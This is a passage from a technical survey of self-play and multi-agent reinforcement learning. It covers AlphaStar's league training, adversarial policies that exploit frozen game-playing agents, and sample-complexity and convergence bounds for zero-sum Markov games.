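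Double oracle also stalls here, and exploitability does not reveal it. Three evenly spaced points near the centre form a weak rock-paper-scissors, and an equal mixture of them draws on average against every opponent, so the algorithm stops. An equal mixture of three points at the edge would also draw on average, but each point would beat its target by a larger margin. Balduzzi and colleagues want a population capable of these larger wins, so in their variant of PSRO each policy in the equilibrium trains only against those it beats or draws with. In the disc game, this pushes the points outward. Training each point against the policies that beat it would pull it inward, because rock would become more like scissors to beat paper.

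Balduzzi and colleagues tested the variant on Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide ten coins among three areas and the player with more coins in an area wins it. They compared the methods by letting each side choose its best mixture of the policies it had produced. With the same number of training steps, the variant did best and self-play did worst. Self-play was at a disadvantage because only its final policy counted. When they kept all its past policies, self-play did slightly better than double oracle and fictitious play, but not better than the variant.

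### The spinning top

A learner might need an enormous population if real games were as cyclic as the disc game. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed that games people enjoy are most cyclic at middling skill and become more transitive towards the top. One beginner's style can lose to another's, but skill should decide most results among the best players.

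To measure this, they solved the game between all the available policies and put the policies used in the equilibrium in the first layer. They removed these policies, solved the game again to find the next layer, and continued until no policies were left. A large layer means that players at that level need many different policies to avoid exploitation. In games such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on 3 by 3 and 4 by 4 boards, the middle layers were the largest. For most games, they generated about 1,000 players from search programs of different strengths, including some that tried to lose.

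They also trained small populations from the weakest players upward, each time replacing the oldest member with the weakest available player that beat the population on average. Populations below a critical size went round in cycles. Larger ones reached the strongest players in almost every game, but no population size was enough in the disc game.

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that full-sized Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies. In their construction, each player uses its early moves to encode an identity number on its own half of the board. Once both players have read each other's number, they look up which of them is supposed to win, and the loser resigns. The proof works for any pattern of wins and losses, but nobody would play this way, and the proof doesn't show that cycles disappear among the strongest policies.

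The evidence for that part comes from samples. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same shape in more than 10,000 human games of xiangqi (Chinese chess), with the most non-transitivity at middle ratings. Czarnecki and colleagues also found it in StarCraft II, but they warn that their data came from AlphaStar's training, in which later players had learned to beat earlier ones, so the shape may reflect the training more than the game. Blotto and Kuhn poker, a three-card game, did not fit the pattern. A sample of general players also leaves out policies trained to beat one particular opponent, and attacks on strong Go programs have since provided evidence against the claim.

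### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players build bases and armies in real time and see only the parts of the map near their own units. Each player chooses one of three races with different units. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepMind's AlphaStar, which first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded human games. It then trained in a league of 12 learning agents, which regularly added frozen copies of themselves as opponents. After 44 days the league had produced almost 900 players.

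Three main agents, one for each race, were meant to play humans. The other nine were exploiters, trained to find weaknesses so that the main agents could learn to fix them. A main exploiter resembles the challengers that Littman trained against his soccer policies in 1994, except that its opponents keep learning. Once it beats them, a frozen copy of it becomes one of their training opponents.

Vinyals and colleagues set these rules for the league:

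| Agent | Opponents | When it adds a frozen copy | When it goes back to the imitation policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent (3) | 35% current main agents, 50% all frozen players, 15% old main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | At regular intervals | Never |
| Main exploiter (3) | Current main agents, with their earlier copies as practice while it wins less than 20% of games | When it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time | After every copy |
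| League exploiter (6) | All frozen players | When it beats every player in the league in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time | After a copy, with probability 25% |

The resets encourage exploiters to look for new weaknesses. An exploiter doesn't have to play well in general. For example, an early attack that any prepared opponent could stop is still useful if the main agent isn't prepared for it.

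Agent A picks frozen opponent B with probability proportional to (1 − P[A beats B])ᵖ, where a larger p gives more weight to the hardest opponents. If A wins 90%, 50% and 20% of its games against three opponents and p = 2, it plays them about 1%, 28% and 71% of the time. Under fictitious play, A would play each a third of the time and waste many games on an opponent it already beats. It might also neglect a rare but effective counter-strategy, because one opponent among hundreds barely affects its average result.

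Vinyals and colleagues tested these choices in a smaller experiment with one map and one race. The ratings below use the Elo scale, on which a 200-point advantage means winning about three games in four. The last column gives each agent's win rate against the past version of itself that it did worst against, averaged over training.

| Opponents of the main agent | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
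|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Hardest past versions more often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest, half hardest | 1,540 | 71% |

Ordinary self-play produced a strong player that kept losing to some of its own past versions. Fictitious play largely avoided this but, despite its convergence theorem, had the lowest rating for the same amount of training. The mixture had the highest rating and the best results against past versions. Adding main exploiters raised its rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Vinyals and colleagues measure exploitability by the score of the whole league when each side chooses its best combination of players. This score rose from 6% to 35% with main exploiters, and to 62% with league exploiters as well.

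Human data made an even larger difference. Without it, the main agent's rating was 149, compared with 603 for the best program built into the game. Random exploration is very unlikely to discover a strategy that takes thousands of correct steps, and an exploiter that can't play the game can't find weaknesses in its opponents.

On the official online server, the final agents reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of active human players. The imitation policy alone ranked above 84%. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, so opponents could not study it and prepare for it, and Vinyals and colleagues say the matches do not directly measure how exploitable it is under repeated play. Within the training league, the main exploiters did worse over time, which suggests that the main agents had become harder to exploit. But each exploiter had limited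 training time after a reset, and a stronger one might have found more weaknesses. In 2023, *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reported that exploiters trained towards specific goals were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's.

### The cost of a best response

Computing a best response takes one line of arithmetic in rock-paper-scissors but a full reinforcement-learning run in StarCraft or poker. In those larger games, fictitious play and double oracle need a new run in every round. Even at the 1/t rate of the rock-paper-scissors example, reducing exploitability to 0.01 would take 100 runs.

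Most practical versions save time by accepting worse responses. Neural fictitious self-play keeps training the same two networks instead of starting again, and the parallel version of PSRO trains a fixed number of policies at once. Karthikeyan and Pant (2025), who apply fictitious play to simulated racing in *DiffFP*, warn that cutting each run short fills the population with undertrained policies. David Leslie and Edmund Collins showed in 2006 that fictitious play still converges with approximate best responses if the errors shrink to zero.

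AlphaStar's 12 agents trained continuously, apart from the exploiters' resets, but each used 32 of Google's specialised chips for 44 days. Together, that is about 46 years of computing on a single chip. The extra work may not be worthwhile for games with hidden information. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) carried out over 7,000 training runs and found that methods based on fictitious play and double oracle did not outperform simpler policy-gradient methods.

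## Training an opponent against a frozen victim, from 2019

Testing a finished policy requires only one best response, rather than a new one in every round. A researcher freezes the policy, called the victim, and trains a new opponent to beat it. Littman did this in 1994 by training challengers on a 4 by 5 grid. From 2019, researchers applied the same test to neural networks that had trained by self-play, in some cases for a billion steps or more. Some of these networks lost to opponents that could barely play the game.

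### One player instead of two

Suppose the victim is the minimising player and takes action b in state s with probability σ(b | s). The adversary then faces an environment with

P_σ(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b σ(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

r_σ(s, a) = Σ_b σ(b | s) r(s, a, b).

The left-hand sides depend only on the adversary's action, so they define a Markov decision process with the original states and discount factor. Its optimal policy is a best response to the victim. For example, against the defender who guesses left 60% of the time, r_σ is 0.6 for going right and 0.4 for going left.

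The adversary doesn't need to know σ, because games against the victim supply samples of P_σ and r_σ. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, let the adversary play unlimited games against the victim but not see its weights. They note that engineers usually freeze a safety-critical system after validating it, so retraining can't introduce new faults. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *SUB-PLAY*, call this kind of training victim-play.

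Treating the opponent as part of the environment can be a mistake when the opponent may change. Holeček and Lisý (2026) point out in *NashDreamer* that a program that models a game without seeing its opponent's actions cannot separate the rules from the opponent's habits, so its model holds only against that opponent. Such a model is enough for an adversary as long as the victim stays the same. If the victim keeps a memory of earlier moves, as a recurrent neural network does, the state must include that memory. The adversary still has a single-player problem, but part of the state is hidden.

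Training produces some policy π̂, which may fall short of the best response. No policy earns more against σ than the best response does, so

V(s; π̂, σ) − V(s) ≤ max over π′ of V(s; π′, σ) − V(s) = exploitability of σ.

The adversary's result is only a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, because a longer or luckier search might find a stronger adversary. In a symmetric game, an adversary that wins more often than it loses proves that the victim is exploitable, apart from sampling error. The victim may still be exploitable if the search finds no such adversary.

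In an asymmetric game, the value V(s) may be unknown. The test can still show that the victim and its usual opponent π₀ were not in equilibrium, because their duality gap is at least V(s; π̂, σ) − V(s; π₀, σ).

### What different test opponents can reveal

Versions of the policy saved during self-play can serve as test opponents without further training. Playing against them tests whether the policy has forgotten how to beat an old strategy, as AlphaStar's ordinary self-play agent had. But because they come from the victim's own training, they are unlikely to use a strategy that is new to it.

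Self-play can settle on policies that neither player can improve with a small change, even though a very different policy would win. Gleave and colleagues expected their attack to work even then, because the adversary starts from random weights and trains against the frozen victim. The adversary may exploit only a single weakness, and it may lose to every other opponent.

An opponent that learns together with the victim, as AlphaStar's exploiters did, helps the victim improve but is less useful for measuring how exploitable the victim is. If the opponent's win rate falls, the victim may have improved, or the opponent may have got stuck. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, give the example of an adversary that learns to play paper against a victim that always plays rock. If the victim switches to scissors, the adversary's win rate drops from 100% to zero, although the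 victim is as exploitable as before. Measuring the policy that joint training produces requires freezing it and training another opponent against it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) did this for Solly, a program that plays Liar's Poker, with a separate opponent for each seat at the table.

### Simulated robots that lose to a fallen opponent

Gleave and colleagues attacked the simulated humanoids and ants that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play. The victims had trained for 680 to 1,360 million steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, in about eight hours on four processor cores. It learned by PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, and received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw.

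In You Shall Not Pass, a runner, here the victim, tries to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. The normal blocker won 47% of games against the runner. The adversary won 86% while lying contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without touching it. By the bound above, the runner and the normal blocker had a duality gap of at least 39 percentage points, so self-play had not brought them to an equilibrium.

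To find out how the adversary won, Gleave and colleagues made a "masked" copy of the victim that always saw its opponent in a typical starting position, whatever the opponent did. The table gives the blocker's win rate.

| Blocker | Against the normal victim | Against the masked victim |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Blinding the victim made it play worse against a normal blocker, as expected, but made it almost unbeatable for the adversary. The adversary hardly obstructed the victim physically and won by influencing what it saw. An ideal decision-maker would never do worse with extra information, because it could ignore it.

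The results also form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, because each blocker does better against a different victim. If these four policies were the only ones available, the victim would do best to play blind in a random third of its games, which would hold both blockers to winning about 57% of the time. A new adversary could then train against that mixture.

Results varied more in the other games. In the penalty shootout, the adversary again won without standing up. In humanoid sumo, a player that falls loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of its games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less than the best of the normal opponents did. In ant sumo, the attack mostly failed.

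Gleave and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of sumo to dimension, the number of values through which the adversary can influence what the victim sees. A humanoid's joint positions supply 24 such values, and an ant's supply 15. But the ant also has four legs, so it can stay upright after a bad move that would topple a humanoid.

*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) compares two versions of a game, Simple Push, that differ only in whether the players can send each other messages. A defender knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and an aggressor has to work it out by watching the defender. The attack found no adversarial policy in the original game, which had no messages. In the second version, each player could send the other one of 50 symbols at every step. An adversary playing the defender then received almost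 twice as much reward as the self-play defender had. An adversary playing the aggressor gained little, perhaps because the defender already knew the target and had less need to watch the aggressor.

### Did the victims merely meet unfamiliar input?

Neural networks often perform badly on inputs unlike those in their training data, and the victims had presumably trained against few opponents that curled up on the floor. If any strange behaviour would have beaten them, the adversaries' wins showed little beyond this general weakness.

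Gleave and colleagues tested this with two untrained opponents, one that moved at random and one that exerted no force at all. Both won less than 1% of games in sumo and You Shall Not Pass. They also measured how much the activity inside the victim's network differed from its activity against a normal opponent. The adversary produced the most unusual activity, but the random opponent came close and still almost never won, so unusual activity alone does not explain the adversary's 86% win rate.

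The objection is stronger for the penalty shootout, where the random and motionless opponents won 30% to 50% of games. Much of the adversary's success there may therefore need no special explanation.

Exploitability counts losses in unfamiliar situations too, since a best response may lure the victim into them. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) uses this idea in its test opponent for Connect Four. The game has about four trillion positions, too many to compute an exact best response, and a policy that imitates an expert may do well against perfect play because it has memorised the usual positions. The test opponent first steers the game away from those positions, then plays winning moves once the learner makes a mistake.

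The objection does limit how much we can infer about the adversary's skill from its win rate. The adversary that lies on the ground wins only 1% of its games against the masked victim, which shows that it has not learned to block.

### Retraining the victim

As a defence, Gleave and colleagues retrained the victim in You Shall Not Pass against the adversary that had beaten it. The adversary's win rate fell to around 10%, but the victim could no longer play well against a normal blocker. Training against both opponents worked better, although the normal blocker won 57% of games, about ten percentage points more than before retraining.

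They then froze each retrained victim and repeated the attack. The new adversaries won at least as often as the original one had, this time by lying flat so that the runner tripped over them. This suggests that retraining removed the first weakness but left another. The new adversaries also beat the original victim.

Czempin and Gleave tried training victims against many opponents from the start. Their main test was laser tag, which they made zero-sum by taking a point from any player who was hit. Self-play victims trained for 25 million steps, and an adversary needed fewer than 15 million on average to start winning, although some victims withstood the attack. Victims that had trained against 20 to 80 opponents generally took longer to beat, and larger groups helped more. Every opponent trained for as many steps as the victim, so a group of 80 required 81 times the victim's own training.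 In Simple Push, using more than two opponents had no significant benefit.

They measured how much training an adversary needs before it wins. Exploitability ignores how hard the best response is to find, so this measure can distinguish between victims that exploitability cannot. *Approximate exploitability* gives the example of two chess programs, one that loses only to a single brilliant line of play and one that always resigns. They are equally exploitable because both lose every game against a best response.

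### Adding search to the attack

An attacker that knows how the victim chooses its moves can look ahead accurately, which makes it stronger. *Approximate exploitability* combines AlphaZero's search with a copy of the victim's policy. On each of the attacker's turns, the method works as follows:

1. It samples the hidden part of the game, such as the victim's cards, with the probabilities that the victim's past actions imply.
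2. It simulates play from there. The search chooses the attacker's moves, and the victim's policy supplies the replies.
3. After many simulations it picks a move and trains its network as AlphaZero does.

Suppose a poker victim is equally likely to hold a king or a jack, and always raises with a king but only one time in five with a jack. After a raise, the chance of a king is 1/(1 + 0.2), or about 83%, so five in six simulations should assume a king. The search does not use the victim's actual card, because a best response has to work without it.

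In small games one can check the search against the exact duality gap. The next table shows that gap and how much of it the search found, for a policy that plays at random and for one trained by A2C, another policy-gradient method.

| Game | Policy tested | Exact duality gap | Found by the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | Random | 1.56 | 1.47 |
| Liar's Dice | A2C | 1.58 | 1.53 |
| Leduc poker | Random | 4.74 | 4.07 |
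| Leduc poker | A2C | 4.78 | 4.46 |

The search found between 86% and 97% of the gap. When a table replaced the network, it found 4.72 of the 4.74 gap for random play in Leduc. An ordinary match would not have revealed most of the problem. In Leduc, a policy very close to equilibrium won 0.72 per hand against the A2C policy, about 30% of what a best response would have won.

The learned attack can also miss simple weaknesses. In a larger poker game, it won only 69% of what could be won from a player who always calls, while a method with built-in poker knowledge won 99%. Against a random player, the learned attack won 99% and the other method 65%. Each result is a lower bound on what can be won, so a tester can run several attacks and keep the highest.

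For chess and Go, *Approximate exploitability* trained its own version of AlphaZero. The chess program was fairly weak and could beat the Stockfish engine only up to level 5. The attack beat a copy saved after 50,000 rounds of training but failed against copies with 100,000 or more. It probably failed because an attacker that never wins has nothing to learn from, so the failure is weak evidence of how exploitable the later copies were.

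The Go program was stronger, and its network alone won every game against two established programs. The attacker still learned to beat it, though learning took longer when the victim ran more simulations per move. The attacker kept playing until the board was almost full. Both players then passed, which ended the game, and the attacker won on points.

The victim's network gave passing such a low probability that the search hardly examined it until the end, and the network then rated the final position as a sure win. In one game, enough search brought that rating down to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the victim passed anyway because passing had already collected so many visits. *Approximate exploitability* suggests that such boards had come up only at the very start of training and that the network had since lost the ability to evaluate them correctly.

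Human players would have removed the attacker's dead stones and given the victim the win. Most Go software leaves them on the board, so the attack exposed a real mistake under the rules in use, but not a weakness in what people would call Go skill. Later attacks on the program KataGo raised the same dispute.

Attacks on this scale require a lot of computation. The attacks on chess and Go used 68 of Google's specialised chips for a day. In Leduc poker, computing an exact best response takes 30 millionths of a second, while the learned one took 150 seconds.

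### Attackers that predict more or see less

Bui and colleagues trained an imitator on the victim's observed behaviour instead of giving the adversary a copy of the victim. The adversary received the imitator's prediction of the victim's next action. In the version below, the imitator also learned to make the adversary's task harder. They compared this version with Gleave and colleagues' attack and with a 2021 attack by Guo and colleagues, which rewards the adversary for lowering the victim's return as well as for raising its own.

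| Game | Normal opponent | Gleave and colleagues' attack | Guo and colleagues' attack | Attack with imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty shootout | 28% | 48% | 80% | 89% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38% | 56% | 68% | 67% |
| Humanoid sumo | 7% | 22% | 36% | 72% |
| Ant sumo | 39% | 10% | 2% | 3% |

The imitator helped most in humanoid sumo. The attack that used it still won 66% of games there when Bui and colleagues hid the victim from the trained adversaries, while the other two attacks won 1% or less. In ant sumo, the attack with the imitator won only 3% of games but won or drew 80%.

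The older attack won 56% of games in You Shall Not Pass, whereas Gleave and colleagues had reported 86% for the best of five adversaries. A single run can therefore greatly understate a victim's weakness, even when the method is known to work.

Ma and colleagues studied attackers that have to act on partial observations of the game. The victim is still frozen, so only the attacking side learns. They tested this in a chase between teams, with predators as the victims and their prey as the adversaries. Their method trains a separate policy for each number of predators in view. Because some of these cases are rare, it shares experience between similar ones. In one setting with three predators, for example, the prey saw none of them only 4% of the time.

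The attack cut the predators' performance to 52% of normal when random gaps hid some of them from the prey, and to 56% when viewing distance was limited. It worked even if the prey saw no predators at all. Although this seems similar to the robot results, much of the drop may reflect sensible fleeing that would work against any predator. The prey were faster than the predators and mostly learned to run for the edge of the map, while the baseline prey moved in a straight line until they hit something.

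One can also keep the opponent and vary the situation. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) divided a simulated football pitch into 160 cells and searched for starting positions from which a fixed program did much worse than a reference policy. The search can find errors that would rarely come up from kick-off, so an opponent may be unable to force them in a real match, in which case they would not count towards exploitability.

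### Taking away the victim's actions

In Kujur (2026), *When Actions Disappear*, the attacker sees what the victim sees and can remove a legal action before the victim chooses, but is not itself a player in the game. The victim keeps learning during the attack. Kujur tested this in Leduc poker and in versions of it with more cards. The table gives the victim's average result per hand.

| Situations the victim can face | No removal | Random removal | Learned removal |
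|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 |
| 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 |
| 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 |
| 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 |

Learned removal did 2.2 times as much damage as random removal in the smallest game and 4.8 times as much in the largest. The ratio grew mostly because random removal became less harmful. But the choice of target clearly matters. In a separate test in standard Leduc, where both attackers removed actions in the same number of situations, the victim lost 2.32 per hand to the learned attacker and 1.03 to the random one.

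Victims did not recover with further training, which Kujur describes as a failure to adapt. But removing actions creates a different game with a lower value for the victim, and learning cannot raise the payoff a player can guarantee above that value. One would need to solve the altered game to tell whether the victims learned badly or were simply in a worse position. Because the game is different, their losses do not measure exploitability in ordinary Leduc.

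Kujur also used a three-card game to compare a frozen opponent with one that kept learning. The victim lost 0.84 per hand to the frozen opponent and 0.98 to the learning one. Kujur concludes that self-play amplifies the attack, but the uncertainty on the 0.84 figure is 0.36, so the difference may be due to chance.

### When the adversary sabotages itself

Victim-play relies on the game being zero-sum. Suppose that in the café-or-park game, player 2 could also cancel the day, making both friends lose a point. An adversary trained to minimise player 1's payoff would always cancel, and player 1 could not prevent this or learn anything from it.

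Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, rule this out by requiring the adversary's policy to be a best response to at least one policy its partner might play. Cancelling is never a best response, but going to the park is a best response to a partner who also goes there, and it exposes a player 1 who only ever goes to the café. In a zero-sum game the requirement changes nothing, because the most damaging policy is already a best response to the victim.

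To enforce the rule, Lauffer and colleagues give the adversary a training partner called a manipulator. They train the adversary only to earn a high reward with the manipulator, and they train the manipulator to play so that what the adversary learns will work badly with the victim. The manipulator's updates take into account how a change in its policy would alter the adversary's next learning step.

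They tested the method in Overcooked, a game where two cooks prepare dishes in a cramped kitchen. A self-play policy scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with the adversary. The victim played as if the cooks would pass each other clockwise, but the adversary went anticlockwise, which would have been reasonable with another partner.

In a coin-collecting game, the ordinary attack reduced every victim's reward to zero by not collecting coins. The rational version only reduced a self-play victim's reward from 0.98 to 0.96. A second rational attack, which searched for behaviour that another policy could handle but the victim could not, cut the same victim's reward to 0.16.

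## How much play is needed to reach an equilibrium, from 2020

The simulated robots that lost to a fallen opponent had trained for up to 1.36 billion steps, and their designers had no theory for determining whether that was enough. Researchers have since worked out how much play is sufficient for games small enough to store in a table. The earlier convergence theorem for minimax-Q guarantees the right answer only in the limit. R-max has a polynomial bound, but it concerns the reward collected during learning and does not imply that the learner ends with a near-equilibrium policy.

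Several papers from 2017 to 2019 bounded the play needed to find an equilibrium, but they relied on assumptions that made exploration easy. Some let the learner query a simulator about any state and pair of actions. Another assumed that either player could reach every state whatever the other did. *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bai and Jin, 2020) and a paper by Qiaomin Xie and colleagues from the same year did not need such assumptions.

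These results concern games in which each episode starts in the same state and lasts H steps. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1 and is not discounted, so the return lies between 0 and H. The game has S states, and one player has A actions while the other has B. An algorithm's sample complexity is the number of episodes it needs to output, with high probability, a pair of policies with a duality gap of at most ε.

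### Optimism for both players

Bai and Jin's algorithm controls both players and keeps two estimates for every state and pair of actions, one too high and one too low. Before each episode it works backwards from the last step, computing

Q_up(s, a, b) = r(s, a, b) + Σ P̂(s′ | s, a, b) V_up(s′) + β

Q_low(s, a, b) = r(s, a, b) + Σ P̂(s′ | s, a, b) V_low(s′) − β,

where P̂ is the observed frequency of each next state. The bonus β covers the uncertainty in P̂ and shrinks as 1/√t after t tries of that entry. If the bonus were exactly 1/√t, an entry that averaged 0.5 over 25 tries would have bounds of 0.3 and 0.7. After 100 tries the bounds would be 0.4 and 0.6. Halving the uncertainty takes four times the data, which is why ε appears squared in the bounds below.

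The maximising player acts on Q_up and the minimising player on Q_low, so each is optimistic about its own prospects. An untried entry has an upper estimate of H and a lower estimate of 0, which gives both players a reason to try it. Each player's best action depends on what the other does, so in each state the algorithm treats Q_up as the maximising player's payoffs and −Q_low as the minimising player's, and both play a Nash equilibrium of that matrix game.

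With high probability, V_up at the start of the game is at least what a best response would earn against the current minimising policy, and V_low is at most what the current maximising policy would earn against a best response to it. Their difference is therefore an upper bound on the duality gap, even though the learner has never played against a best response. If the difference is large, play tends to reach entries that have been tried only a few times, and their bonuses shrink.

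Over K episodes, the duality gaps add up to at most about √(H⁴S²ABK). Dividing by K bounds the average gap by about √(H⁴S²AB/K), which falls to ε once K reaches H⁴S²AB/ε². The policy pair from a randomly chosen episode then has an expected gap of at most about ε.

The drawback is that this algorithm is hard to compute. Since Q_up and Q_low differ, the matrix games are general-sum, and finding their Nash equilibria is PPAD-complete. This problem doesn't arise when players take turns, because only one player has a choice in each state. For simultaneous moves, Bai and Jin offer a second algorithm that explores first. For each state in turn, it defines a reward for reaching that state and trains the two players to maximize it together. It then solves the estimated game, which is easy because that game is zero-sum. This algorithm needs more episodes, by another factor of H.

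### Comparing the bounds

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Bai, Jin and Yu, 2020) then introduced two algorithms that do not estimate transition probabilities. Its version of Nash Q-learning updates one entry at a time, as minimax-Q does, but keeps an upper and a lower estimate of each value. Nash V-learning does not store values for pairs of actions.

In *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2021) returned to estimated transitions with an algorithm called Nash-VI. It replaces the hard-to-find Nash equilibrium in each state with a coarse correlated one, which a linear program can compute. It also uses smaller bonuses. Part of each bonus is a fraction, of order 1/H, of the expected difference between V_up and V_low at the next step. This lets the main part shrink by a factor of √S, which reduces the number of episodes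 needed by a factor of S. Basing the main part on the observed variance of the next state's value, instead of the worst case, reduces the number by a further factor of H.

The table compares the bounds as of early 2021. The last two columns set H = 10 and give the number that multiplies S/ε².

| Algorithm | Episodes needed | A = B = 5 | A = B = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and Jin's first algorithm | H⁴S²AB/ε² | 250,000 × S | 100 million × S |
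| Nash Q-learning | H⁵SAB/ε² | 2.5 million | 1 billion |
| Nash-VI | H³SAB/ε² | 25,000 | 10 million |
| Nash V-learning | H⁶S(A + B)/ε² | 10 million | 200 million |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | H³S(A + B)/ε² | 10,000 | 200,000 |

All entries leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they show how the requirements grow but do not predict actual training times. The lower bound comes from the single-player case. If the minimising player has only one action, the game is a Markov decision process, which is known to need H³SA/ε² episodes in the worst case. Swapping the roles gives the same bound with B in place of A.

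With five actions each, there are 25 pairs of actions and 10 single actions, so a learner that tracks single actions instead of pairs reduces the play needed by at most a factor of 2.5. With 100 actions each, there are 10,000 pairs and 200 single actions, and the factor is 50. V-learning gets this reduction, but its bound grows with H⁶, while Nash-VI's grows with H³. In a ten-step game, V-learning's bound is smaller only when each player has more than 2,000 actions.

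A learner can avoid trying every pair of actions only if the rewards guide its exploration. Liu and colleagues prove that a learner that explores before seeing any rewards needs at least about H²SAB/ε² episodes, because it cannot tell which pairs will matter and has to try them all.

### A bandit algorithm in every state

Nash V-learning treats each state as a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees only that action's payoff. Some bandit algorithms keep regret low even if an adversary chooses the payoffs, and in V-learning the opponent acts as the adversary. The regret of such an algorithm depends on how many actions the learner has, not on how many the opponent has.

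On each visit to state s, the maximising player does the following. The minimising player does the same with the signs reversed.

1. It draws an action a from its current policy and observes the reward r and the next state s′.
2. It moves its estimate V(s) towards r + V(s′) plus a bonus.
3. It charges action a with a loss of H − r − V(s′), divided by roughly the probability with which it chose a. The other actions get no charge on this visit.
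4. It gives each action a probability that falls exponentially with the action's weighted total of past losses.

The division in step 3 makes up for missing information. If the learner plays an action with probability 0.1, it sees that action's result on only a tenth of its visits, so it counts each result ten times. On average, every action then gets about the right loss. The updates don't use the opponent's action b, so each player can run them separately.

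When both players have low regret in a zero-sum matrix game, their average policies approach an equilibrium. In a game with many states, the average is harder to play, because the estimated value of a state, V(s), combines estimates of the next state's value, V(s′), from many different times. The policy that V-learning outputs therefore has to follow these estimates back through training. It first picks a past episode at random. In the first state, it picks one of the visits made to that state before the chosen episode, favouring recent ones, and plays the policy used at that visit. In the next state, it picks from the visits made to that state before the visit it last picked, and it repeats this until the episode ends.

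Bai and colleagues prove that this nested mixture is close to equilibrium, but playing it requires storing the policies from every episode. Nash-VI outputs an ordinary policy for each player, taken from the episode in which V_up and V_low were closest. During training, however, it needs a central controller to sample the two players' actions jointly.

### From averages to the current policy

A guarantee for a learner's average policy may not hold for its current one. In fictitious play, for example, only the average approaches equilibrium. This matters because a deployed system usually plays with one network, often the latest. Averaging the weights of two neural networks doesn't generally average their behaviour, and keeping thousands of old networks to choose from takes a lot of storage. A last-iterate guarantee bounds the duality gap of the current policies.

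Many standard learning rules lack this guarantee even in matrix games. Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026) recall in *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* that gradient methods and multiplicative weights, the family of rules that includes V-learning's bandits, may cycle or move away from the equilibrium.

Matching pennies shows how. Let u be player 1's probability of heads minus its probability of tails, and v the same for player 2. Player 1 expects uv, and both numbers are 0 at equilibrium. If both players take gradient steps of size η,

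u ← u + ηv and v ← v − ηu,

then u² + v² grows by a factor of 1 + η² at every step. With η = 0.1, the players move about 0.5% further from equilibrium each time, until one of them reaches a pure strategy.

Optimistic gradient descent/ascent corrects this by having each player act as if the opponent will repeat its latest policy. When neither player is near a pure strategy, player 1's update is u ← u + 2ηv − ηv′, where v′ is the opponent's previous value, and player 2's changes in the same way. With η = 0.1, the distance to equilibrium soon shrinks by about 0.5% a step.

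Wei, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Last-iterate Convergence of Decentralized Optimistic Gradient Descent/Ascent in Infinite-horizon Competitive Markov Games*, ran this method in every state of a discounted Markov game. The matrix game in each state depends on how the players will act in later states, so it keeps changing as they learn. To steady it, they used a separate table of values that changes more and more slowly. Both players follow the same rule and both converge, whereas an earlier method gave them different learning rates and guaranteed convergence only for the slower learner.

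The method is also rational in Bowling and Veloso's sense. Each learner uses only the states, its own actions and its rewards, so a fixed stationary opponent affects it just as a part of the environment would. The learner therefore behaves as it would in a game where the opponent has only one action, and it converges to an equilibrium of that game, which is a best response in the original game.

But the players in Wei and colleagues' method are not fully independent, because they have to hold their policies fixed for an agreed number of steps while they gather data, then update together. To choose that number, they need to know how long it can take to get from one state to another.

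### Learning from one's own rewards alone

*Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2023) removed the coordination. Each player runs a bandit algorithm in every state and updates it at every visit, without seeing the opponent's actions or exchanging messages. To stop the policies from cycling, the algorithm adds a reward for randomness, called entropy regularisation, which deep-learning methods also use. The altered matrix game has a single equilibrium, and the current policies move towards it. This equilibrium differs slightly from the true one, so the algorithm gradually reduces the extra reward.

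Cai and colleagues prove that the duality gap after t steps is at most about t^(−1/(9+ν)), where ν can be any positive number. This is very slow, since even at a rate of t^(−1/9), halving the gap takes 2⁹ = 512 times as much data. A smaller ν brings the rate closer to t^(−1/9) but increases another factor in the bound, L^(2+1/ν), where L is the longest expected time to get from one state to another. This factor is L³ when ν = 1 and L¹² when ν = 0.1.

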